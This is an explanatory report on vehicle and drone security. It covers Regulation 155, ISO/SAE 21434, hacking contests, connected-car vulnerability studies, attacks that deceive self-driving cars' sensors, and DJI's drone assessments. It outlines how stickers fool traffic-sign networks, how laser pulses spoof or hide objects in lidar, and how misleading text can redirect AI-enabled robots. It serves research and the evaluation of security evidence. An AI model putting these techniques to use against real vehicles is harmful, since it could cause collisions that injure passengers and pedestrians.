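If a car type was first approved before 1 July 2024 and its manufacturer could not have followed the certified procedures during development, the manufacturer only had to show that it had adequately considered security. This concession also covers later extensions of those approvals, so a newly built car may have a design that never went through the full process. The current text, in force since 10 January 2025, also covers motorcycles and other light vehicles, with a similar concession for types approved before July 2029.

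Governments were discussing further changes in 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In April the United Kingdom pointed out a gap in how the regulation treats automated driving. Manufacturers must manage risks from their suppliers, but this requirement doesn't cover customers, such as companies that run driverless taxis. If a taxi company's control room can switch off the automated driving system remotely, an attacker who breaks into a workstation there may be able to do the same. The HACMS builders had left a similar gap by assuming that an authorised operator may send any command. The UK proposed adding such threats to the regulation's annex, and suggested that manufacturers tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

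In May, five governments, including Germany, France and the UK, proposed that the same authority issue both the company's certificate and the vehicle's approval. At present, one country can certify the procedures and another approve the vehicle, so neither authority may have all the information. An earlier UK paper had warned that such a rule would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. Germany also asked how the duties after production could work if a manufacturer closes down, since its cars may remain on the road for years. These were working papers, not binding rules.

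### What ISO/SAE 21434 adds

Regulation 155 sets out what a manufacturer must achieve, and most of the industry relies on an engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), to achieve it. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the two correspond closely, but the regulation does not make the standard compulsory.

In the standard, verification checks whether the design and the finished components meet their security specifications. Validation takes place on the whole vehicle and checks whether its security goals are adequate for the threats it faces and whether the vehicle achieves them. For the electric van, an engineer would verify that the door computer rejects an unlocking command with an invalid signature. During validation, a tester might find that anybody can reset a customer's password on the app and then send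 a command with a valid signature.

The standard calls for independent judgment in audits of a company's procedures and in assessments of a product's security, but the auditors and assessors may work for the same company if they are sufficiently separate from the project. This resembles IEEE's internal form of independence. Only the regulation requires someone from outside the company.

Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues (2023) report in *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity* that the standard recommends test methods such as fuzzing and penetration testing only in very general terms, and that technical services, vendors and suppliers mostly work out the details themselves. The survey also found that the industry borrows penetration-testing methods and tools from office computing and treats the car's individual computers as the main targets.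 Testers who concentrate on single components can miss an attack path that runs through several, as the one in the Jeep did.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* sets the framework for approving new vehicles before they go on the market. An engineer at Horiba MIRA, a British vehicle-testing company, listed the challenges of Regulation 155 for the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. The article's heading for the first challenge is "No type approval, no sale".

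The United States uses self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and sells them without prior government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls, but its cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises that guidance as advice to use layered protection, prioritise safety-critical systems, and detect and recover from attacks promptly.

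Under self-certification the electric van could reach customers sooner, and the manufacturer would have a strong financial reason to avoid a recall. But that pressure comes mainly after someone has found a flaw, as it did with the Jeep. Under type approval the manufacturer must at least show an outsider its reasoning in advance. For American buyers the practical difference is smaller than the difference in law, because a company that sells the same model in Europe has to prepare for type approval anyway. Buyers don't get that benefit from models sold only in the United States.

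Regulation 155 would have required Fiat Chrysler to consider remote attacks, document its defences and keep monitoring for new threats after the sale. This might have prevented the Jeep attack, since researchers had published a similar one in 2011. But the company could still have listed a barrier between the entertainment system and the transmission as a defence, tested it poorly and avoided detection if the authority's sample did not include it.

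### What contestants still find

At Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking contest in Tokyo, security researchers win money for breaking into car equipment using zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about. Contestants found 49 zero-days and won $886,250 in 2025, according to *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, a report by the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative. In 2026, they found 76 and won $1,047,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

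The number depends on the prizes, the targets and who enters, so the rise from 49 to 76 does not show that cars became less secure. Most of the targets were not cars. Childs's lists of entries for the first and last days of the 2026 contest include replacement entertainment units, charging stations, and only one system built into a car, Tesla's entertainment system. The French firm Synacktiv took over that system through a USB connection by combining two flaws. The attack required access to the car, and the result does not mention control of the brakes or steering. None of the entries on those days tried to fool a car's cameras or laser sensors.

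The contest is therefore stronger evidence about equipment around the car than about Regulation 155. An owner who replaces an approved car's radio installs a computer that the authority never examined with that car, and a public charger belongs to someone other than the car's owner.

Several contestants also found the same flaws. On the last day of the 2026 contest, seven of the 13 successful entries used at least one flaw that was already known. Such overlaps can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in a radio and another finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. If the second team found the same share, 40 per cent, of all the flaws, the total would be 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20, of which the two teams have found 14. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the difficult ones. The contest's results do not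 allow a reliable estimate, because teams choose different targets and stop when they have enough flaws for a prize.

Makers had 90 days to fix the flaws found at the 2025 Pwn2Own Automotive contest before the organiser published them, according to Security Affairs' *Participants in the Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 earned $886,250*. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, which researchers have also tried with robot makers. But Halfacree reports in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Ends with 49 New Zero-Days* that several flaws from the 2024 contest were still unpatched a year later.

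### Flaws in apps, websites and cloud services

A Swedish study of connected cars found that over a third of reported vulnerabilities were outside the vehicle. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published it in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026. They collected 413 vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024, mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, and sorted them by the software affected, their severity and the development stage at which they arose.

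External applications (apps, websites and cloud services) accounted for 36.2 per cent of the flaws, according to Öz. Chips and their embedded software made up 23.5 per cent and telematics 14.8 per cent. Nordqvist reports that about 45 per cent of the flaws were rated high severity. The flaws arose most often during coding, and next most often during design. The team also ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in car software or its development, and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code shared by many products.

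The share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade, according to the announcement that accompanied the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*. Basu and Staron (2025) help explain the change in an earlier paper, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*. They searched the same database for 2018 to September 2024, starting with 172 car-related keywords. They adjusted the search so that "Audi" did not match "audio", removed irrelevant entries by hand, and sorted the remaining 1,663 flaws into eight categories.

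In their yearly counts, reports about external applications rose from about 16 a year in 2018–2021 to about 61 a year in the next 33 months. Over the same two periods, total reports about chips and embedded software fell from 903 to 118. The 903 included a spike in 2019, when researchers reported many flaws in Qualcomm chips. The external share of all reports rose from 6 to 32 per cent, but with the chip flaws excluded it rose only from 28 to 41 per cent. Much of the shift therefore reflects fewer reports about chips, although reports about external applications did increase.

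Basu and Staron also counted software for car rental, dealerships, insurance and parking in the external group. A flaw in a rental company's booking website might expose customers' addresses without giving anyone access to a car. Their counts add up to about 530 flaws for the period in which the 2026 study counted 413, so the total depends considerably on how researchers select and sort the entries.

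*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) also supports the general finding. It places 321 vulnerabilities, 49.5 per cent of its collection, outside the vehicle. Of these, 245 are in cloud platforms, which handle functions such as remote control, software updates and authentication.

None of these figures gives the proportion of cars an attacker could take over. The US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited listed only 17 car-related flaws from the Swedish study's period. Attackers may have used others without anyone noticing, but reported flaws are often difficult or unprofitable to exploit.

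A cloud service can still cause harm on a large scale. In December 2024 it emerged that data from about 800,000 electric cars made by Volkswagen and its sister brands had been openly accessible on the internet for months. The data included precise locations and owners' home addresses. A group of ethical hackers found the exposure after a whistleblower's tip, gHale reports. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider a car's connections to external systems, but the outside test in paragraph 5.1.2 is of a vehicle, so an authority could complete it without examining the storage service that held the exposed data.

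### Auditing the process or attacking the car

Manufacturers have a good practical argument for auditing their procedures instead of attacking every model. Suppose a company sells 20 models and updates the software of each monthly, producing 240 versions a year. If a red team spent six weeks on every version, as in the HACMS assessments, the company would need about 28 full-time teams. Most of their findings would be out of date within a month, while a good procedure for checking updates applies to all 240 versions.

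Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible to standardise one detailed test procedure for the whole vehicle and its whole life, because vehicles are so complex and each large manufacturer has its own methods. Procedures also matter after a flaw becomes known. A company that can identify every model with a vulnerable software library and update it remotely will protect more drivers than one that passed a single attack test but relies on owners to install fixes.

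Critics can reply that an audit may certify only the paperwork. A company can have a thorough procedure for penetration testing but assign the work to an inexperienced team with three days to finish. The records would show a completed test with no serious findings, as they would after six weeks' work by experts, and an auditor who reads only the records may not be able to tell the difference. A document could also easily have described the Jeep attack as impossible if its writer believed that the entertainment system was separate from the transmission.

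Regulation 155 requires a physical test as well as documents, but the manufacturer's documents largely determine what the authority tests. An authority could correct this at modest cost by giving a few attackers an approved model each year, with access to its connected services, and letting them ignore the manufacturer's list of risks. Any serious flaw they found would be a reason to examine the company's procedures and other models more closely.

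## Deceiving the sensors of self-driving cars

The researchers who took over the Jeep first had to reach its internal network, but an attacker can deceive a car's sensors without breaking into any of its systems. For example, a patterned sticker on a stop sign could cause the car's neural network to miss the sign, so that the car drives on, even though the camera records the sticker accurately and the software processes the image as intended. A reviewer would find no mistake in the code, and a penetration tester who attacked the car's radio links would miss the problem.

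### What the attacker changes

A camera measures light, and a neural network identifies signs, lane markings and people in the image. An attacker can deceive the network by altering the scene in front of the camera. A printed pattern can stop the network from detecting a real sign (a hiding attack) or make it detect a sign that is not there (an appearing attack). The attacker can also use light alone. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which a projector showed false traffic signs to a car's cameras.

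Road markings are another target. Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, misled Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance into the wrong lane with minor changes to the road, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. Thermal cameras, which help cars and drones detect obstacles in the dark or fog, can register phantom obstacles when other heat sources are nearby, as heise online's *Study* reports. Some newer vehicles and robots use AI models that also read text, and misleading words in their surroundings can redirect them, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026).

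Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the sensor records a surface 30 metres away. Many measurements form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. If an attacker's stronger pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records a surface at 15 metres instead. With enough well-timed pulses, the attacker can make a wall appear in the point cloud where the road is empty.

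The attacker can hide an object by flooding the sensor with pulses, which requires much less knowledge of the sensor's timing. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), this turns the point cloud into near-random noise. A pedestrian in the jammed part of the scene then doesn't appear in the sensor data.

Satellite positioning also depends on timing. A receiver computes its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of ten nanoseconds in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by three metres, roughly the width of a lane. If an attacker spoofs these signals, as in the example of the delivery drone, the car may steer to correct a false position error and leave its route.

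Many autonomous vehicles work out their position by matching lidar scans with one another or with a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can disrupt this process. Conventional lidar attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where the surroundings offer many features to match, but false points that changed from scan to scan in a coordinated way were more successful. The paper also proposed a defence that compares the lidar result with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement. A laser cannot alter their readings, although their errors build up over time.

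### From recorded data to the road

Researchers can try such attacks in increasingly realistic settings:

| Setting | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Thousands of trials on one detector | Printing, weather and the car's reaction |
| Simulation | A virtual car that steers and brakes | Imperfect real sensors, and the difficulty of aiming at a moving car |
| Small model car | A real camera and motors | Road speeds and a carmaker's software |
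| Full-size test car on a closed track | Real sensors at real distances | Other traffic, and the software's reaction if a person drives |
| Production car on a closed site | The software that customers use | High speeds and a view inside the software |
| Production car on a public road | Ordinary traffic, light and weather | Repeatable conditions, and attacks too dangerous to try |

Many attacks that work on recorded data fail at a later step between the sensor and a collision. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes these steps for laser attacks. For a car to hit an object hidden by a laser, the lidar must miss the object, the car must rely mainly on lidar, the effect must continue while the object is close, and the planning software must choose a path through the object. A trial on recorded data covers only the start of this sequence. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks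 on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which used small hardware cars, cites earlier work in which detectors missed more than 70 per cent of objects but the complete driving system still behaved normally.

Full-size cars are expensive, and fitting research software to one takes a lot of work. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), one team connected Autoware, a free driving system, to a real car's controls to test emergency stopping and attacks on pedestrian detection, and documented the difficulties for others.

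A few researchers have tested commercial systems directly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving conditions. A result from one car does not show whether other makers' cars have the same weakness.

### Altered signs and four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which the researchers had borrowed or rented. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, described the study as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The researchers tried three published hiding attacks, which use patterns meant to keep a sign from being detected. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed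 each pattern against two freely available detectors and hoped that it would transfer, meaning that it would also fool a network it was not designed for.

On the roof of an empty car park, the team stuck the patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car toward the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations, and the team tried each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

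The car displayed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations, and the attack worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the attacks' inventors tested transfer. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial model.

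Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised the altered speed limit signs. One of the attacks had a published transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent, and for that attack a commercially available car was easier to fool than the academic networks.

Each combination was tried only three times. An attack that works 60 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 16 chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work intermittently. The researchers reply that each approach gave the car many chances to miss the sign, and that 30 tries would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

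They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, as if each brand used the same system in all its models.

#### A memory for signs

Many of the failures likely occurred because the cars remember signs that are no longer visible. The team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds.

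A car with this memory needs only one clear view of a sign, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach. But memory cannot explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car fooled by two attacks had it.

### Why success on single frames misleads

Researchers usually calculate attack success rates from single camera frames. But if a car retains signs it detected in earlier frames, this rate can differ greatly from the probability that the car behaves incorrectly.

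Suppose a sign is in view for five seconds, and the car stores it after one second of clear detection. A hiding attack that works in any given second with probability 0.8 has to work in all five:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

An appearing attack has to work only once. If it works in any given second with probability 0.2, the probability that the car stores a false sign is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67

The attack with a 20 per cent rate is therefore twice as likely to deceive the car as the attack with an 80 per cent rate.

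These formulas simplify those of Wang and colleagues, who applied theirs to the published attacks. One attack hid a stop sign in 47.5 per cent of frames on average, but in only 3.1 per cent of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign, where a car with memory would almost certainly have stored it. The estimated success rate over the car's whole approach to the sign was 5.2 per cent for an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

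For another set of attacks, the team estimated that those creating a false sign would transfer to unfamiliar networks 64 per cent of the time, and those hiding a real sign 12 per cent of the time. However, the team tried only hiding attacks on the production cars. The low success rate of 6.67 per cent therefore doesn't show that the cars resist false signs, which their memory would make more effective.

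The low speed in the car park may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and about three seconds at 35 mph. By the same formula, an attack that hides a sign with probability 0.9 in each second would hide it for the whole approach about 10 per cent of the time at 5 mph and 73 per cent at 35 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because a sticker that works in one second is likely to work in the next.

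*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) found that a false object's consistency over time affected braking more than its exact position did.

#### Combining sensors

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar or radar, a technique called sensor fusion. Whether this makes an attack harder or easier depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can hide a pedestrian from the camera with probability 0.8 and, independently, from the lidar with probability 0.5. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, the attacker has to fool both, and succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report one, the attacker has to fool just one of them, and succeeds 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 per cent of the time.

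A car that brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle will also brake for a phantom that only one of them reports. Designers have to weigh this risk against the risk of ignoring a real obstacle that only one sensor detects. A tester who does not know their choice cannot predict the car's response from separate tests of the two sensors. Attacks on the sensors may also be coordinated. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) examines deception in which the camera and lidar receive matching evidence of the same false object.

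### Lasers against lidar

For years, researchers tested laser attacks almost entirely on one lidar model, the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023) compared nine models, including newer ones that vary the timing of their pulses or send them in a recognisable pattern. Manufacturers had added these features mainly to keep nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but security researchers expected them to stop many attacks.

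The team could draw precise false objects, such as a car or a person, only on the old VLP-16, though earlier papers had assumed that attackers could do this in general. Flooding removed the points in an area of ten by ten metres, enough to hide five cars. It also worked on newer sensors, though poorly on some that check the pattern of their pulses.

One of the researchers quoted in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* (2024), a university press release, said such attacks could directly trigger emergency braking and collisions. At that point, the team had attacked real sensors from no more than ten metres away and had tested the effects on driving only in a simulator.

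#### A moving car and a hidden pedestrian

Several of the same researchers then tested the attack on a private road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a roadside laser at a lidar on an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h toward a pedestrian who stood two metres from the lane. In earlier experiments, the laser's target had moved at no more than 5 km/h.

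The attack hid the pedestrian from one newer sensor, the Livox Horizon, at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Twenty metres is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian there could not reliably stop in time.

The results for a sensor that checks its pulses, the Hesai AT128, are harder to interpret. The researchers developed a stronger attack for it and reported success rates of 100 per cent beyond 40 metres. But their detector often missed the pedestrian even when nobody was attacking it. Subtracting its published detection rates from 100 gives the share it missed without an attack, and the attack success rates at 60 km/h give the share it missed with one:

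| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 68% | 27% |

The attack had a large effect beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it made no measurable difference, and a "success rate" of 50 per cent there reflects a poor detector. Any attack success rate needs to be compared with the system's failure rate without the attack, because otherwise the system's own failures are counted as successful attacks.

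#### A crash at walking pace

The team also attacked a small development vehicle running the Autoware self-driving software. Without interference, the vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into it. In another trial at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that existed only in its lidar data and stayed there until the attack ended.

In the collision test, a laser made a software-driven vehicle crash, but the vehicle had an older lidar, the VLP-32c, and its speed was limited to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. Separately, the researchers used a laser to hide a pedestrian from a fast car with a newer sensor. They consider a crash at high speed very likely to be feasible. This is a reasonable inference, but no trial combined a fast car, a newer sensor and driving software.

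A commercial car might also detect the interference. Sato and colleagues think the random pattern of points should not be hard to spot, and suggest that the car could then slow down. Recovering the hidden scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* proposes using the raw returning light, because the finished point cloud may no longer contain enough information.

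### Leading a car to another destination

Most of these attacks try to cause a single mistake. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, which tries to control where a car goes over a whole journey. The attacker's vehicle drives in front of the victim and displays patterns that make the victim's vision system steer left or right. It estimates the victim's position and changes the pattern when the victim strays from the planned route. It also obeys traffic lights and stop signs, so that both vehicles appear to drive normally.

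In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack led the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes, or 87 per cent. This rate measures the outcome that matters to a passenger, unlike a rate based on frames. The attacker can also correct a failed turn at the next opportunity, which someone who has left a sticker on a sign cannot do.

The physical trial used a DonkeyCar, a small model car, so the evidence for full-size vehicles comes from simulation. A robotaxi that compared its position with its planned route might detect the detour, unless the attacker also sent false signals to its satellite receiver.

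### What the makers know

Wang and colleagues could not find out why one production car was so much easier to fool than the others. Its maker may have adjusted the detector to avoid false alarms or still have been using an older network design. The researchers ruled out stored maps as the reason for the failed attacks, since no map would include temporary signs on a car park roof. They were less sure about ruling out sensor fusion. For 12 of the 13 brands that they knew offered sign recognition, the websites and manuals mentioned only a camera, but the cars may also use other sensors.

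The makers of self-driving cars could investigate sensor deception quickly because they have the training data, know which sensor takes priority when sensors disagree, and can replay a failed approach frame by frame. They also know whether a later software update has fixed a weakness. Developers seldom publish such tests, so outsiders have little to compare their own results with.

Public research agencies funded much of the sign study and the road tests with lasers, and the researchers chose their own methods. In IEEE's terms, the researchers had strong technical, managerial and financial independence from the makers, but they had no better access to the production cars than a customer would.

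The manufacturers had some influence over what the public learned. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four cars and, under an agreement with them, did not identify the cars. They instead published a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One of the five was not tested, and the list does not show which car the attacks fooled. Owners of these models therefore cannot tell whether the finding applies to their car, and the maker of the fooled car faces less pressure than Fiat Chrysler did after *Wired* named the Jeep.

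Before publishing the road tests, Sato and colleagues informed leading companies that use lidar in automated cars and acknowledged that robotaxis may have their own defences. Neither team reported a fix.

Manufacturers may also dispute that these are security flaws. Experts told FreightWaves that the attack on Tesla's lane-keeping fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. A false road marking may go untested if a company's security staff consider it a road hazard and its safety staff consider it sabotage.

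## DJI's drones: an assessment the maker paid for and an audit Congress ordered

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, hired OnDefend to test its drones, whereas the researchers who stuck patterns on road signs had no contract with the carmakers. OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) covers two drones and lists no flaw of medium risk or above. DJI used it as evidence in a dispute with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC had barred DJI's new products from the American market in December 2025. Congress had ordered a national security agency to judge DJI's equipment first, but the published decision mentions no test of any DJI drone.

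### Five months with two drones

Between 21 October 2025 and 13 March 2026, OnDefend, a security company in Florida, tested the Air 3S, a consumer drone, and the Matrice 4E, a business drone. It also tested their controllers and the apps that fly them, DJI Fly and Pilot 2. OnDefend bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the others from existing dealer stock, which made it hard for DJI to supply specially prepared ones.

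In the software tests, the team recorded the controllers' network traffic before, during and after flights. It also intercepted messages between the apps and their servers and tried to take over the controllers' operating systems.

For the radio tests, the team scanned the laboratory from 1 MHz to 6 GHz with the drones switched off, then again with them running, and examined any new signals. It could trace a signal to a single chip by removing parts one at a time and holding tiny antennas against the circuit boards. The team also jammed the control link, replayed recorded signals and sent malformed messages. Separately, it compared the chips with the list of expected parts.

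OnDefend found no hidden backdoors, no data going abroad and no workable way to hijack either drone. It rated ten findings as low risk and recorded 13 observations, its term for behaviour that is not a vulnerability. The low-risk findings include login tokens exposed in web addresses, weak encryption settings and a network port that an attacker could overload. DJI has changed the default Wi-Fi password that drones shared and is working on the remaining problems.

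Some of these results are narrower than the summary suggests. DJI's Local Data Mode is meant to keep flight data off the internet, and OnDefend found that the flight apps sent no user data while it was on. But the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect, so OnDefend advises owners who want complete isolation to switch off the controller's network connection too. OnDefend also calls the control link "fully resistant" to jamming, which can only mean that the link withstood the jamming OnDefend tried, since no radio link can withstand unlimited noise. That jamming had to stay within legal limits.

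OnDefend seems to have given the drone's firmware, the software that flies it, less attention than the apps. It describes decompiling the apps to study their code. For the firmware, it describes listing the versions and sending malformed messages to any network services it found. The list of components tested does not include DJI's servers or the systems DJI uses to build and sign updates.

Outsiders cannot check the risk ratings either. OnDefend refers readers to a technical details section for its specific findings, but the published copy appears to omit that section and gives only the findings' titles.

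### When the client chooses the tester

In a press release on 4 June 2026, Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said, "We commissioned this independent assessment." OnDefend calls the work "DJI-authorized" and does not mention a fee, but companies normally pay for the tests they commission. DJI also authorised the rules of engagement and worked with the testers on possible fixes before the assessment was finished.

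None of this means OnDefend hid anything. It published the titles of some unflattering findings, and buying the consumer drones independently was a real safeguard. Tom's Hardware's *Independent cyber audit finds zero malware or backdoors in DJI drones* notes that the firm also inspects TikTok's US platform. That work gives OnDefend a lot to lose if the government stops trusting it, but the firm also has a commercial interest in clients who need to reassure that same government.

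A client can bias the public evidence even if every tester is honest, by publishing only the good results. Suppose a drone has a serious flaw that a competent team would miss 30 per cent of the time. If the maker commissions one test, it has a 30 per cent chance of a clean report. If it commissions three independent tests, the chance that at least one comes back clean is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The maker could then publish that report and keep the others private. There is no sign that DJI did this, but a reader of one clean report cannot rule it out. A maker could remove the doubt by letting a regulator or a group of customers choose the tester, and by promising in advance to publish the full results.

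### Sixteen flaws found without a commission

In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Nico Schiller and colleagues (2023) attacked DJI drones on their own initiative. The team, mostly from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, studied several models, from the small Mini 2 to the larger Mavic 2. They didn't have the source code, so they took apart the firmware and hardware to work out how the drones' components exchange commands.

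They then built a fuzzer for DJI's command format and ran it on real drones. It looked for crashes and also for unwanted changes in the drone's data, such as a new serial number. The data checks caught some errors that an ordinary fuzzer would miss.

The team found 16 vulnerabilities. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the operator's smartphone, and the researchers could crash a drone in flight that way. Other flaws gave them enough control of the software to bypass safety limits, such as the no-fly zones around airports. They also decoded DroneID, a signal in which DJI drones broadcast their own position and the operator's. The signal was unencrypted, so anyone with cheap radio equipment could locate the operator. The researchers told DJI about the 16 flaws before publishing, and the company took steps to fix them.

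OnDefend's result may differ from the German team's for several reasons. OnDefend tested newer models, and DJI may have improved its software after 2023. The German team also concentrated on the firmware, which OnDefend's published method covers least. Running the 2023 fuzzer on the Air 3S and Matrice 4E would be a useful check.

### What section 1709 required

Section 1709 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 gave the government until 23 December 2025 to assess two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel. DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes the main provision, under which "an appropriate national security agency shall determine" whether the companies' communications or video surveillance equipment poses an unacceptable risk. If the agency found such a risk, the FCC had to add the equipment to its Covered List. Listed products cannot receive the authorisation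 they need for sale.

The words DJI quotes require a decision but do not prescribe a laboratory test, although people often call this an audit. *DJI Urges Federal Agencies to Initiate NDAA-Mandated Security Review* (McNabb, 2025) explains that DJI would go on the list automatically if no agency decided in time. This default gave the agencies little reason to start work, because an agency that distrusted DJI could get the equipment listed by doing nothing, and one that cleared DJI would be held responsible if something later went wrong.

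DJI wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to say it would welcome an investigation, but received no reply. On 1 December it wrote again to five national security agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

On 21 December, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House concluded that all foreign-made drones and critical drone components posed an unacceptable risk. The decision was not in the form DJI had asked for. It also covered the equipment named in section 1709. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) put all of it on the Covered List the next day.

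The law requires a decision by an agency, but a group made this one. The FCC argued in a footnote that the group's decision was enough because several appropriate agencies had agreed. The published reasons cite earlier government guidance, the use of drones by drug cartels and in wars, and the security of the 2026 World Cup, but include no test results. DJI told the court that, as far as it was aware, no national security agency had specifically investigated its products. The agencies may hold classified evidence, but nothing public shows that anyone examined a DJI drone for this decision.

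### The government's case and DJI's

In the decision the FCC published, the agencies argued mainly that some foreign governments can compel companies to hand over live images and location data, or to change a drone's behaviour through a software update. They feared that a foreign state could disable American police forces' drones all at once, tamper with particular devices or withhold updates. They also wanted the United States to make its own drones so it would not depend on foreign suppliers in a war.

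DJI replies that its products are secure and that technical evidence does not support the concerns behind the listing. It points out that the FCC's decision did not identify a specific, documented vulnerability. In court it argues that the ban exceeds the FCC's legal powers and violates the constitution, and that fire departments, police and energy companies rely on its drones. It estimates its losses for 2026 at more than $1.5 billion. It attributes about $700 million of that to 14 existing products whose recent authorisations the FCC set aside, and the rest to 25 models it planned to launch.

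The two sides have different threat models. OnDefend looked for functions already hidden in the drones and for flaws that an outsider could exploit. The agencies worry that the manufacturer might follow a government's orders, perhaps years after the sale. A clean test therefore addresses only part of their concern, and no security test can settle whether a country should make its own drones.

The agencies' remedy relies on the place of manufacture, which is a poor guide to ordinary security. An American-made drone that uses the PX4 autopilot with message signing switched off could comply with the rule and still accept commands from an unauthorized sender. The rule also treats drones from allied countries like those from China, although the argument about compulsion depends on each country's laws.

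In IEEE's terms, the three efforts compare as follows:

| Effort | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence | Question it can best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnDefend | Good: own staff and tools | Partial: DJI authorised the rules | Weak: DJI commissioned it | Where did these drones send data during the test? |
| Schiller and colleagues | Good: own methods and fuzzer | Good: no contract with DJI | Good: no commission from DJI | Did this firmware have exploitable flaws? |
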